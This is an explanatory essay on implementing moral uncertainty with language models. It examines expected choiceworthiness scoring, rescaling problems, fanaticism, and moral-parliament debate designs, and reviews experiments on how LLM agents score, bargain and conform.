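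The prompt also has to make clear that a score measures how wrong an act is under a theory, not how likely the theory is to forbid it. A model could assign a 95% probability to deontology forbidding a white lie and the same probability to its forbidding murder. If those probabilities were used as scores, the two acts would be rated equally bad.

Absolute prohibitions are harder still to score, because no finite number represents them. If the model may write "minus infinity", any nonzero credence in such a theory determines the verdict, and if both options break an absolute duty, both totals are minus infinity and can't be ranked. A fixed range of scores avoids these problems, but it turns the prohibition into a strong preference, which is a different theory. Szabo and colleagues make a similar substitution, since their numbers for deontology draw on threshold deontology, the view that duties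 are very strong but can give way when enough is at stake.

### Putting the scores on one scale

In the lever case, pulling wins with a total of +0.7 when deontology gives it a penalty of 2. It loses once the penalty passes about 3.6, and at a penalty of 10 its total is −2.9. Deontology opposes pulling in all of these versions, but the theory doesn't determine whether its objection is worth 2 or 10 of utilitarianism's points.

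One response, which Szabo and colleagues adopt explicitly, is to assume that the scores are comparable as they stand. In their model, multiplying every theory's scores by the same positive number changes nothing, but rescaling one theory's scores alone changes the theory itself. They argue that large differences in magnitude can be real. For instance, international law prohibits torture whatever the consequences, and some utilitarians think that the far future involves enormous stakes. Shrinking such scores to match other theories' scores would then lose part of the theory.

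The opposite response is to give each theory equal influence. Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. He wanted to calculate the standard deviation over a broad, representative set of actions, so that a theory's scores could still reflect the unusual importance of a particular choice. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* reports that such a set is difficult to choose, and its experiment used only the options under consideration.

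With two options, that shortcut removes the stakes from the calculation. The standard deviation of two scores is half the gap between them, so after the division every theory has a gap of exactly 2. In the lever case, pulling now scores −2 under deontology and +2 under each of the other theories, for a total of −0.90 + 0.70 + 0.40 = +0.2, whether deontology's original penalty was 10 or 10,000. The procedure has become a vote weighted by credence, with 0.55 for pulling and 0.45 against.

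The shortcut also makes the verdict depend on which options are listed. Suppose the model adds a third option, derailing the trolley into a crowd, which deontology scores at −4, utilitarianism at −20 and contractualism at −10. Every theory ranks it last, but it greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian and contractualist scores, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks those theories' support for pulling the lever. The total for pulling drops from +0.2 to about −0.38, and the verdict becomes "leave the lever alone". Without the rescaling, pulling would still score +0.7.

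A prompt's author will probably avoid all this by asking for scores from 0 to 10, but that isn't neutral either. Suppose the model gives pulling the lever 2 under deontology, 8 under utilitarianism and 6 under contractualism, and gives inaction 8, 2 and 5. With the same credences as before, pulling totals 4.9 and inaction 5.3, so the procedure recommends inaction. The ranking under each theory is the same as before, but the gap between the two scores under deontology is now as large as the gap under utilitarianism.

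### Fanaticism and two ways around it

Szabo and colleagues prove that fanaticism is always possible under expected choiceworthiness, so the firefighting robot, which followed a theory with 1% of its credence, is not a special case. For any set of theories and options, and any credence above zero, someone can add theories whose combined credence is no greater than that credence and whose scores determine the ranking. In the lever case, a new theory with a credence of 0.001 reverses the verdict if its score for pulling is below about −700. A scaffold that lets a language model invent its own scale risks this problem, because the model can write −700 as easily as −7.

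Their first remedy is a trimmed mean. For each option, the procedure sorts the theories by score, discards the lowest-scoring theories up to a total credence of k, does the same at the top, and averages the rest. With k at 0.1, the robot discards its strict deontology, leaving only utilitarianism, and goes left. Trimming stops theories from dominating in this way only when their combined credence is k or less.

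The second remedy is to choose the option with the highest median score. An option's median score is the one at which the theories' credences, added up from the lowest score to the highest, reach one half. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule isn't fanatical at all. But when one theory has more than half the credence, it decides every case, however high the stakes are according to the other theories, so the rule gives the same verdicts as "my favorite theory".

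| Rule in the lever case | Deontology scores pulling at −2 | Deontology scores pulling at −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | +0.7, pull | −2.9, leave |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | +0.7, pull | −2.9, leave |
| Highest median | +1, pull | +1, pull |
| Divided by standard deviation | +0.2, pull | +0.2, pull |

Trimming has no effect here because every theory has a credence above 0.1. It protects against extreme scores from theories with very low credence, but a prompt is more likely to produce a bad scale for a theory with substantial credence.

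Szabo and colleagues suspect that moderate trimming is the best compromise, because making a rule less fanatical also makes it less responsive to stakes. They object to fanaticism partly on democratic grounds, since a society would hardly accept a robot that ignored what 99% of its people believe. They think their results apply equally to one person's doubts, but the objection seems weaker in that case, to the extent that caution about a small chance of doing something terrible is a reason to use the sum. A 0-to-10 scale limits fanaticism more crudely. On that scale, a theory with a credence of 0.01 can shift the difference between two options by at most 0.1, however grave the choice is under that theory.

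### Credences that change with the option

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* assigned equal credence to consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics because philosophers in the PhilPapers survey split almost evenly among them (32%, 31% and 37%, respectively).

*Accounting for Context* argues that a survey isn't enough, because some theories are harder to apply in some situations. A robot with little time and computing power can apply the rule "help the person in immediate danger", but it may forecast consequences badly. In the paper's example, a hospital under military blockade is on fire. The left room holds scarce insulin, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and deontology with 0.4. Because the value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, the utilitarian forecast for the left room gets a reliability of 0.1. Multiplying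 utilitarianism's credence by this reliability gives 0.06, while deontology stays at 0.40. Rescaled to sum to 1, the credences for the left room are 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

Using different credences for each option can produce a verdict that every theory rejects. In a second version, act utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and a related rule-based theory scores them 4 and 3. The credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The totals are 2.2 for left and 2.61 for right, so right wins although both theories prefer left. The paper describes this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and doesn't treat it as necessarily a fault.

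But the reversal depends on where each theory's scale starts. If the second theory had used 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, keeping the same gap, the totals would be 1 for left and 0 for right. In ordinary expected choiceworthiness, that change makes no difference because it shifts every option's total by the same amount. Credences that vary by option therefore require the theories' scales to agree on their starting points as well as their units. A model that revises its credences while scoring each option, without reporting the change, could have the same problem, which is another reason to fix the credences beforehand.

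### Who does the sum

The system prompt called "Homo Moralis" in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) is an example of leaving the sum to the model. It tells a model playing games for payoffs to calculate

total = (1 − type) × own payoff + type × moral payoff

where the moral payoff is what the model would expect to receive if both players adopted its strategy, and "type" is the weight on this Kantian concern. The formula has the structure of expected choiceworthiness, with self-interest and a Kantian test in place of two moral theories. It also avoids the hardest step, since both terms are payoffs from the same game. A trolley problem has no shared currency of that kind.

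A model that computes the weighted sum itself can also anticipate the total before it finishes scoring. Suppose it has written −2 for deontology and +1 for contractualism and is about to score pulling the lever under utilitarianism. A score of 4 gives a verdict to pull, while a score of 1.5 brings the total to about −0.18 and gives a verdict to leave the lever alone. Either score would look reasonable to a reader, so a model already biased toward one verdict could reach it without making an arithmetic mistake.

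An experimenter can prevent this by asking for each theory's scores in a separate conversation, without revealing the credences, and having a program compute the weighted sum. The experimenter could also ask the model for its own verdict and check how often it matches the program's, though a mismatch wouldn't show whether the scores or the verdict was wrong.

### The 2023 experiment and its successors

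The experiment in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* predates the practice of prompting chatbots for moral scores. Masashi Takeshita and colleagues at Hokkaido University trained copies of DeBERTa-v3, a language model that classifies text, on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue subsets of ETHICS. The utilitarian score was the model's output, which reflects how pleasant a situation is. The deontological score was the model's probability that an action was permissible for a human being. For virtue, the model picked the most fitting of 695 character traits, and the positive or negative tone of that word was the score. A program then rescaled the scores and added them, giving each theory equal credence.

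On short items from the commonsense subset of ETHICS, the combination was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the virtue model, 76.5% for the utilitarian model and 71.5% for the deontological one. Combining several imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy whatever they represent, so the gain may not depend on using different moral theories. The paper does not report a control that combines three models trained on the same theory with different random starting points, which would have helped test this.

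The researchers also compared the combination with Delphi, another team's model, trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. Three doctoral students in philosophy assessed the outputs. The combination agreed with their judgments on 14 of 16 sentence pairs, and Delphi on 13. The paper's description suggests that the program rescaled each pair separately. If so, equal credences would have made the combination a simple majority vote of the three models. All three students said that neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no moral dilemmas.

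Later researchers replaced the trained classifiers with prompted chatbots, which can give reasons for each score. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate possible actions from five perspectives: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. A program combined the ratings into a reward for training a separate agent. In one task, the agent crossed a grid to fetch milk, ideally comforting crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. In the other, it drove along a five-lane road and had to avoid collisions while rescuing grandmothers trapped in traffic.

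The study compared four ways of combining the ratings, including a majority vote and an equal-weight average, which is expected choiceworthiness with equal credences. Its preferred method, used in engineering to merge readings from several sensors, mostly met the ethical goals best, though it changed lanes more than some alternatives. But it treats moral theories rather oddly, because it gives less weight to a perspective that conflicts with the others, whereas expected choiceworthiness gives a theory less weight only if it is less credible. The method also uses Dempster's rule, which multiplies beliefs and rescales them. If two theories each give an action 0.6 out of 1, their average is 0.6, but the rule gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. A fault is more likely when two independent sensors both indicate one, but it is much less clear that two theories' mild preferences for the same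 action add up to a stronger one.

The ratings were sometimes wrong. GPT-4o-mini would identify a sleeping baby to the right, write that waking it went against its moral goals, and still go right because that led towards the milk, even when the route up was just as short and woke nobody. Dubey and colleagues leave checking the agent's decisions with people or ethicists to future work.

### How good the scores are

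*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check on theory-by-theory scores. It uses 42,501 stories of everyday dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", summarized by GPT-4o-mini. Several models rated the narrator's behavior from 0 to 1 under five headings, including deontology and utilitarianism. The researchers pooled the ratings across models separately for each theory but never combined the theories, so the study tests the inputs to expected choiceworthiness, not the procedure itself.

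The pooling method assumes that an act is either acceptable or unacceptable under a theory and estimates how each model rates acts in each case. It gives more weight to models whose ratings separate the two cases clearly. Yuan and colleagues compared it with a plain average by adding a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. The plain average agreed with the fake model more than with any real one. On deontology, the fake model scored 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement, while the best real model scored 58. Under the pooling method, the fake model scored 50 and the real models' results barely changed. The fake model dominated the average because it used only the extremes, while most real ratings were near the middle. A theory with extreme scores dominates expected choiceworthiness in the same way.

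For 400 of the stories, people recruited online rated the behavior from 1 to 6 under deontology and utilitarianism. The pooled judgment of four models matched theirs on 56.25% of stories for deontology and 60.75% for utilitarianism, compared with about 50% for a coin flip. On stories that people rated totally moral or totally immoral, the figures rose to 67.53% and 77.92%. Some of the disagreement may be due to the raters, who were not specialists. In one story, a man refuses to keep looking after his fiancée's cat after she leaves him. A group of ten Asian raters judged this immoral under both theories, while a group of ten European raters judged it moral under both. The models' judgment matched the Asian group's.

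The prompt may also have made the theories' ratings more similar. It asked for all five ratings at once along with an overall evaluation, and it defined the task as estimating how likely the public was to see the behavior as moral. Deontology and utilitarianism had the weakest correlation of any pair of theories, but it was still about 0.55, so their ratings tended to rise and fall together. If two theories nearly always favor the same option, changing how credence is divided between them will rarely change the verdict.

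Many ratings were probably exactly 0.5, since GPT-3.5's agreement with the pooled judgment on deontology rose from 56 to 78 when Yuan and colleagues counted borderline cases as acceptable. A theory that gives both options 0.5 has no effect on the verdict, even if it holds most of the credence. These were small or older models, and current ones may score better, but a scaffold's author would still benefit from checking the individual scores before relying on their weighted sum.

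### Telling a model to balance

A much simpler method is to tell the model to balance the theories without assigning numbers to them. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, tried this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini on 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas, in which each model had to choose whether to intervene. One condition gave no moral guidance. A deontological prompt described human dignity as absolute and ruled out weighing lives against each other, and a utilitarian prompt told the model to save as many lives as possible. The balancing prompt still made dignity the guiding factor but said that it was not absolute and that the number of lives saved was relevant. The researchers collected 65,575 answers in total, repeating each dilemma 25 times with o3-mini, 25 to 100 times with GPT-4 and 100 times with GPT-3.5. They tested the two older models at several temperatures.

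| Share of answers that intervene | No guidance | Deontological | Balancing | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 70% | 89% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 13% | 73% | 82% |

When the prompt mentioned dignity, GPT-3.5 refused to choose in 69% of answers under the deontological prompt and 80% under the balancing one. GPT-4 largely ignored the deontological prompt. The newest model, o3-mini, followed it closely, but the balancing prompt lowered its rate of intervention by only three percentage points. In the standard lever case, o3-mini never pulled the lever under the deontological prompt and pulled it 96% of the time under the balancing one. Engel and colleagues conclude that o3-mini ignores the instruction to balance.

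That conclusion may be too strong. The balancing prompt contained no credences or scores, so it didn't determine how often a model should intervene. If o3-mini already weighs the two concerns without guidance, an instruction to weigh them should change very little. Its answers did vary with the case. When a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one, it declined 76% of the time under the balancing prompt and 72% of the time with no guidance. The similar rates could mean that the model balances by default or that it ignores the prompt.

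In the footbridge case, where saving five people means pushing a large man in front of a train, GPT-4 chose to push him in every answer under the balancing prompt but in only 80% under the utilitarian one. This is strange because a compromise between two theories shouldn't produce more utilitarian answers than the utilitarian prompt does. The wording may be the cause, since the balancing prompt differs from the deontological one mainly in allowing the model to count lives.

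Adding numbers would make the test much more precise. Suppose a prompt states that pulling the lever scores −2 under deontology and +4 under utilitarianism, and that inaction scores 0 under both. Expected choiceworthiness then favors pulling as long as the credence in deontology is below two-thirds. An experimenter could raise that credence in small steps and record where the model's verdict changes. A model that favors pulling at every step is ignoring the credences, and one that switches at one-half is following the theory with the higher credence regardless of the stakes.

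## Prompts that stage a debate and vote among moral theories

A moral parliament doesn't need to put its theories on a common scale, because each delegate only has to compare the options by its own theory's standards. But someone writing a parliament as a prompt has to decide many procedural details, such as who speaks first, what the delegates may trade and how their votes produce a verdict.

No published study appears to have run the whole procedure, in which model delegates hold seats in proportion to credence, bargain over a moral dilemma and then vote. Researchers have tested parts of it, often with delegates who represent stakeholders or no assigned party. Their experiments are better evidence of how discussion changes verdicts than of which verdict a moral parliament would reach.

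### What a parliament prompt has to specify

The design that needs the least compute has one model write every part. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) contains a prompt of this kind, although its bargainers are the people a decision affects, not moral theories. The model lists these people and the possible actions, including ones the scenario doesn't mention, then simulates a negotiation for mutual benefit and treats the outcome as the moral answer. A model that writes every side of a negotiation can bias it towards the verdict it would have given anyway. Using separate agents, each with its own instructions and conversation, makes that harder but takes more compute.

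Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an automated parliament in which 40% of the delegates represent utilitarianism, 30% Kantianism and 30% virtue ethics, matching people's credence in each. An experimenter could run 40 utilitarian agents or give one agent 40 votes. The count is the same if all the utilitarians vote alike, but 40 agents repeating similar arguments may put more pressure on the other delegates during the debate than one agent does.

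Newberry and Ord let delegates trade votes across motions, propose new options and agree to support a compromise. Vote trading requires several dilemmas on the same agenda, so that delegates can give up votes on dilemmas that matter little under their theory in exchange for votes on those that matter more. The verdict on the lever case might then depend on which other dilemmas the experimenter included.

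The order of voting can also change the result. Suppose three theories with equal seats rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the scaffold holds a vote between two options and then a second vote between the winner and the third, whichever option enters last wins. Newberry and Ord consider such cycles a major theoretical defect of parliaments. Putting all the options on one ballot can avoid the dependence on order, but it doesn't remove the cycle.

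Newberry and Ord describe the rival procedures as parliaments with unusual rules. "My favorite theory" gives the largest party absolute power. Expected choiceworthiness adds up the scores that delegates give each option, and allows no deals or strategic voting. A researcher could therefore collect each delegate's preferences and scores once, before any bargaining, and count them under each procedure. A second vote after bargaining would show how the discussion changed the result.

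Many designs also include a moderator that may summarize the debate, draft the final proposal or pick the winner. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) presents CHAL, a debate system in which the adjudicator's ethical framework is an explicit setting. This is sensible because a utilitarian moderator that drafts the only proposal put to a vote could have more influence than any delegation.

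### Why a lottery should encourage compromise

Suppose a parliament has 60 utilitarians and 40 deontologists, and each side scores its own favorite option at 10 and the other side's at 0. Under majority rule, the utilitarians are certain to get their 10, so they have no reason to negotiate. Under proportional chances voting, they win only 60% of the time, so they average 6 and the deontologists average 4. Both sides would do better with a compromise that the utilitarians score at 8 and the deontologists at 7, which is certain to win if everyone votes for it.

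The rule also gives minorities a less attractive kind of leverage. Ten delegates can threaten to vote for an option that everybody else finds appalling, and the lottery would then give that option a 10% chance of being chosen. A prompt may have to forbid such threats.

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can also settle on compromises that expected choiceworthiness would never select, but this depends on the delegates' attitude to risk. Suppose two theories have equal seats, each scores its own favorite at 10 and its rival's at 0, and both score a third option at 4. Expected choiceworthiness won't select the third option under any credences or any rescaling of either theory. The lottery between the two favorites gives each side an average score of 5, so delegates who judge a lottery by its average will also refuse the third option. Delegates will accept it only if they are willing to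 give up some of that average for certainty.

Newberry and Ord prefer a version in which the delegates wrongly believe that a lottery will decide. This is easy to run with separate agents, because the experimenter can tell them about a lottery and have a program pick the option with the most votes. The deception fails when one model plays every delegate, because its prompt contains the whole procedure, including the real rule.

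No one seems to have tested whether model delegates respond to the lottery's incentive. The closest evidence comes from *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), which compared majority rule with unanimity. In each game, three copies of a model each tried to get the best payoff for their own group. One chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

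GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, each with exactly one plan that would leave everyone better off. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense. Under unanimity, two of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone. Unanimity therefore prevented harm, but it did little to make the delegates look for a compromise. The two delegates who responded to the opening offer made 24 counteroffers under unanimity, and none proposed the mutually beneficial plan.

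Ali then ran 60 games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In one, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups, and the second group's delegate requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered one worth 77, 33 and 71 instead, the second delegate voted no, and all three groups got the fallback. The delegate who stood to lose requested a plan that would benefit all three groups in every game, but the proposer offered one in only six games, even though two of the four plans on each menu qualified. Showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised that number to 31.

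The voters did much better than the proposers. Across both conditions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the delegate whose group would have lost vetoed the other 83. A model can apparently recognize a bad deal for its own side without working out which deals the others would accept. In a moral parliament, it might help to show every delegation what each proposal is worth to it and what it can expect from the lottery. But Ali's delegates could compare exact payoffs, whereas a Kantian delegate would have to come up with its own scores.

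### The Automated Moral Parliament of 2023

In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) designed a system to draft compromises as well as vote on them. Each delegate represents deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics and consists of three models. A generator writes an answer based on the delegate's theory, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the theory.

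Each delegate's answer passes around the circle until every other delegate has modified it. In the paper's example, 20 people on a desert island have to share limited food. The deontologist proposes equal shares because everyone has an equal right to food. The utilitarian changes this to shares based on each person's caloric needs, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The final answer no longer includes the deontologist's rule of equal shares, though it sounds like a reasonable compromise.

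Each delegate's evaluator then scores all the finished answers, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. This last step is expected choiceworthiness applied to jointly edited answers, although Ouwerx and colleagues describe delegates who debate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide. Oddly, they also list expected choiceworthiness as a possible baseline and say it is difficult to automate.

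Training was supposed to provide the incentive to compromise. A modifier would receive a higher reward when its version scored well under its own theory and under all the theories together. It would get a bonus for producing the winning version only if its own evaluator scored that version above a threshold, which would stop it from winning the bonus by abandoning its theory to satisfy the other evaluators. Ouwerx and colleagues doubted that additions alone could reconcile a strict deontologist to an answer that says to pull the lever.

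The researchers built and tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, with scores people had chosen under each theory, then asked them to score 20 new answers. The sum of squared errors was 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. When the chatbots saw no examples and gave each answer a single score for all three theories, the sums were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. On average, the error was 57.3% lower with the first method.

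That comparison was almost bound to favor the parliament, because a single score can't match three different targets. One test item, a rejection of even harmless lies, has target scores of 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best single score is their mean, about 0.63, which still leaves a squared error of 0.45. The single-score chatbots also saw no examples, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of scoring theories individually from that of seeing 40 scored answers. The test didn't include the debate, the modification or the final choice, so it produced no parliamentary verdicts.

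### Two panels on ventilators

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, used a system called ADEPT to run a debate that ended in a vote. Six personas, all played by OpenAI's o3, had to recommend a policy for a group of English hospitals with 32 ventilators and 58 patients who needed one. Each persona had a written set of principles, decision criteria and arguments to avoid. They made opening statements, rebutted one another and then cast secret ballots.

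The first of the four policies gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassesses them every 48 hours and lets doctors move a ventilator to another patient. The second ranks patients by prognosis and settles ties for the last ventilator with a lottery, in which health workers and people from deprived areas get an extra ticket. The third forbids taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The fourth, which received no votes, resembles the first but favors essential workers.

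Zohny ran the debate twice, replacing two of the personas the second time.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess and reallocate | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassess and reallocate | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | No reallocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | absent |
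| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | absent |
| Deontologist | absent | No reallocation |
| Legal arbiter | absent | Tie-break lottery |

The tie-break lottery won by four votes to two both times, but with different supporters. Zohny writes in the abstract that the new members changed the final positions of all four personas who stayed. But only three of the four changed their votes, since the disability-rights advocate chose the same policy twice.

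In the first debate, the consequentialist estimated that reallocation would save six to nine more people. In the second, after the legal arbiter and the deontologist joined, it also counted lost public trust, lawsuits and trauma among staff, and decided that these harms outweighed the extra survivors. A consequentialist should count such harms, but o3 didn't explain where its numbers came from, and Zohny calls the reasoning "adaptively convenient". If a theory's assessment of the options depends on the other participants in the debate, credence alone no longer determines the theory's influence.

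But one run per panel can't show that membership caused the changes. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so repeating the first debate with the same six personas might also have changed a few votes. Ten runs of each panel would have been a much better test. Zohny also suggests that o3 may lean towards policies that seem fair and uncontroversial, which would explain why the same policy won twice.

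ADEPT also differs from a moral parliament in other ways, so it is only indirect evidence about one. Every persona had one vote, regardless of anyone's credence in its outlook, and half the members of the second panel represented a profession or a group rather than a moral theory. If only that panel's deontologist, virtue ethicist and consequentialist had voted, the ban on reallocation would have won by two to one, though the debate would presumably have gone differently without the others. The personas also couldn't add policies to the ballot, so nobody could vote for the nurse's blended version of the first policy, which included trial periods of five to seven days and adjustments for disabled patients.

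### What discussion does to verdicts

The effect of discussion itself is easier to see when the agents don't represent anyone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) compared single models with pairs and trios of the same model. The six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. The groups discussed each dilemma over six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment. Each agent then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

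Groups gave higher ratings than single models in personal dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, as in the footbridge case. Being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by an estimated 1.8. The effect appeared in all six models, although for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in trios. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch to divert a trolley. Discussion might therefore change a parliament's verdict on the footbridge case but not on the standard switch case.

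The shift may not be quite utilitarian, and some of the groups may have just become more permissive. On a questionnaire that separates concern for consequences from respect for rules, the combined results changed significantly only where the beneficial action broke no rule. Llama 3.3 groups became more favorable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes. On another scale, groups became more impartial between people according to the paper's text, but its table shows impartiality falling in five models and willingness to cause harm rising in five.

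Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied how models revise their verdicts. They had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 recent stories from "Am I the Asshole", chosen because commenters disagreed most about them. Each debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. In one protocol, both models answered at the same time and then received each other's answers.

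| Pair | Agreed at once | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict under this protocol, but when the models spoke in turn, it usually agreed with whatever Claude had just written. Nearly 90% of their debates ended in the first round when Claude went first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 seems to have readily adopted another model's verdict unless it had already given its own.

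Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate these tendencies. For each earlier speaker in the same round who chose a given verdict, the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it too were multiplied by 9.2. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, practically no effect, for Claude. If the estimate holds for each speaker, two earlier speakers who agreed would multiply GPT-4.1's odds by about 85. In a parliament whose delegates speak in turn, the first few could decide the outcome before the rest had applied their theories.

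Neither change to the instructions increased agreement. When the prompt gave consensus the same priority as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often. When it told them to prioritize convincing their opponent, they changed their verdicts less often and agreed less often. The newer model DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved differently. It rarely changed its verdict and showed little conformity in either protocol, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current models without new tests.

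Discussion can also make a group's verdicts more extreme. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave 1,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to five models, including Grok 4 Fast, GPT-4.1 mini and a large Qwen model. The models voted privately and, if they disagreed, debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas at the start and 94.7% by the end.

Todorov and colleagues compared the models' preferences with those of the website's human visitors. They estimated how much each feature, such as being human instead of an animal, changed the chance of being spared, then averaged the gaps between models and people. The average gap was 0.209 for the private votes and 0.315 for the group decisions. Models converged on simple rules, like always saving humans over animals, that most people favor less absolutely. On age and gender, where the models disagreed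 more at first, discussion brought them slightly closer to the visitors.

Part of this deterioration comes from how the researchers combined the votes. The average gap for an individual model rose only from 0.277 to 0.313. The pooled private votes did much better than the typical model because different models' biases partly canceled out. On age, for example, Grok initially leaned strongly one way and GPT-4.1 mini leaned the other. Once the models agreed on nearly everything, pooling their votes canceled little of the bias.

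One point in favor of the lottery is that if a program drew one of the five private ballots at random, its choices would on average match the pooled votes, with a gap of 0.209. This method is proportional chances voting without any bargaining. But the draw would sometimes select an option that four of the five models opposed, and a measure based on average preferences doesn't penalize this.

### From a 6 percent standoff to 95 percent agreement

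*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) is mainly about a single prompt that makes a model name stakeholders and uncertainties, but Cooper and Velásquez also tried to get agents to agree. Three agents represented the formal decision-maker, the person most affected by the decision and a third party. The agents did not represent moral theories, and Cooper and Velásquez did not allocate seats according to credence.

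The researchers compared four designs on five scenarios, using GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4o as the agents. When the agents could only debate and choose from a fixed list of actions, all three agents agreed in 6% of debates. This rose to 9% when they could propose new actions and a moderator looked for a synthesis. The agents often proposed new actions, and the moderator produced a coherent synthesis in 82% of debates, but the agents didn't come to agree on it by themselves.

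In the third design, the moderator presented the synthesis to the agents, who could accept it, accept it with modifications, or reject it. No agent rejected it, but full agreement fell to 0% because each agent requested a different modification. The final design added a fifth round, in which the moderator wrote the requests into a new proposal that the agents could only accept or reject. All three accepted it in 78 of 82 debates (95%).

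In the last step, the moderator incorporated an average of 2.98 of the agents' three requests, but the ballot also stopped allowing them to ask for more. Since no agent had rejected the earlier synthesis, an accept-or-reject vote on that version might also have produced a high rate of agreement. The 95% rate excludes 18 debates that never produced a synthesis. Counting those as failures lowers it to 78%.

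Cooper and Velásquez repeated the procedure on 30 scenarios from *DailyDilemmas* with two models. All three agents agreed before the final vote in 22 of the 60 debates and through the vote in another 35, for a total of 57. They report "100% combined convergence", which must include the three debates without full agreement.

The agents may agree because they accepted a good compromise, a vague proposal that promised everyone something, or whatever the moderator wrote last, so their agreement isn't evidence that they found the right answer. A useful control would give them a deliberately bad proposal that mentions all their requests and count how many accept it. Cooper and Velásquez themselves warn that such convergence is not the consent of the stakeholders.

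Four of the 246 final votes were rejections, all from agents whose interests conflicted with a modification that another agent had requested, such as a senior colleague in a case about a whistleblower at a drug company. This is at least some evidence that the agents were reading the proposals. A drawback for the lever case is that the procedure produces a newly written plan, which may not be one of the dilemma's two options.

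### Does each theory get its share?

The main argument for a parliament is that it represents each theory in proportion to its credence. Evidence that models conform to the majority is a serious problem for that argument. In Todorov and colleagues' data, starting in the minority multiplied a model's odds of changing its vote by about 27. If theory delegates behave similarly, a theory with 20% of the credence may end with no votes, even though protecting minorities is one of the main reasons for using a parliament.

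The shift in personal dilemmas could also favor some theories over others. In a parliament of 55 deontologists and 45 utilitarians debating whether to push a man off the footbridge, six deontologists changing sides would be enough to reverse a majority vote. Under proportional chances voting, the same six would raise the probability of pushing from 45% to 51%. In either case, the utilitarians would have more influence than the credence in their theory gives them.

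However, the models in those experiments had no theory to defend. A model told to vote as a Kantian might hold out much longer, and the deontologist on Zohny's second panel did vote against the majority. Huang and colleagues' models nearly always kept to an assigned theory when working alone. That experiment is worth repeating with other agents arguing against the model.

A delegate can change its vote and still represent its theory. Newberry and Ord want delegates to support a compromise as long as their theories prefer it to the likely alternative. An experimenter could check whether this explains a changed vote by having each delegate score the options before and after the debate. If a delegate's vote changes but its scores stay the same, it may have made a deal. If its scores change without any new facts, the debate has probably influenced its view of what its theory implies.

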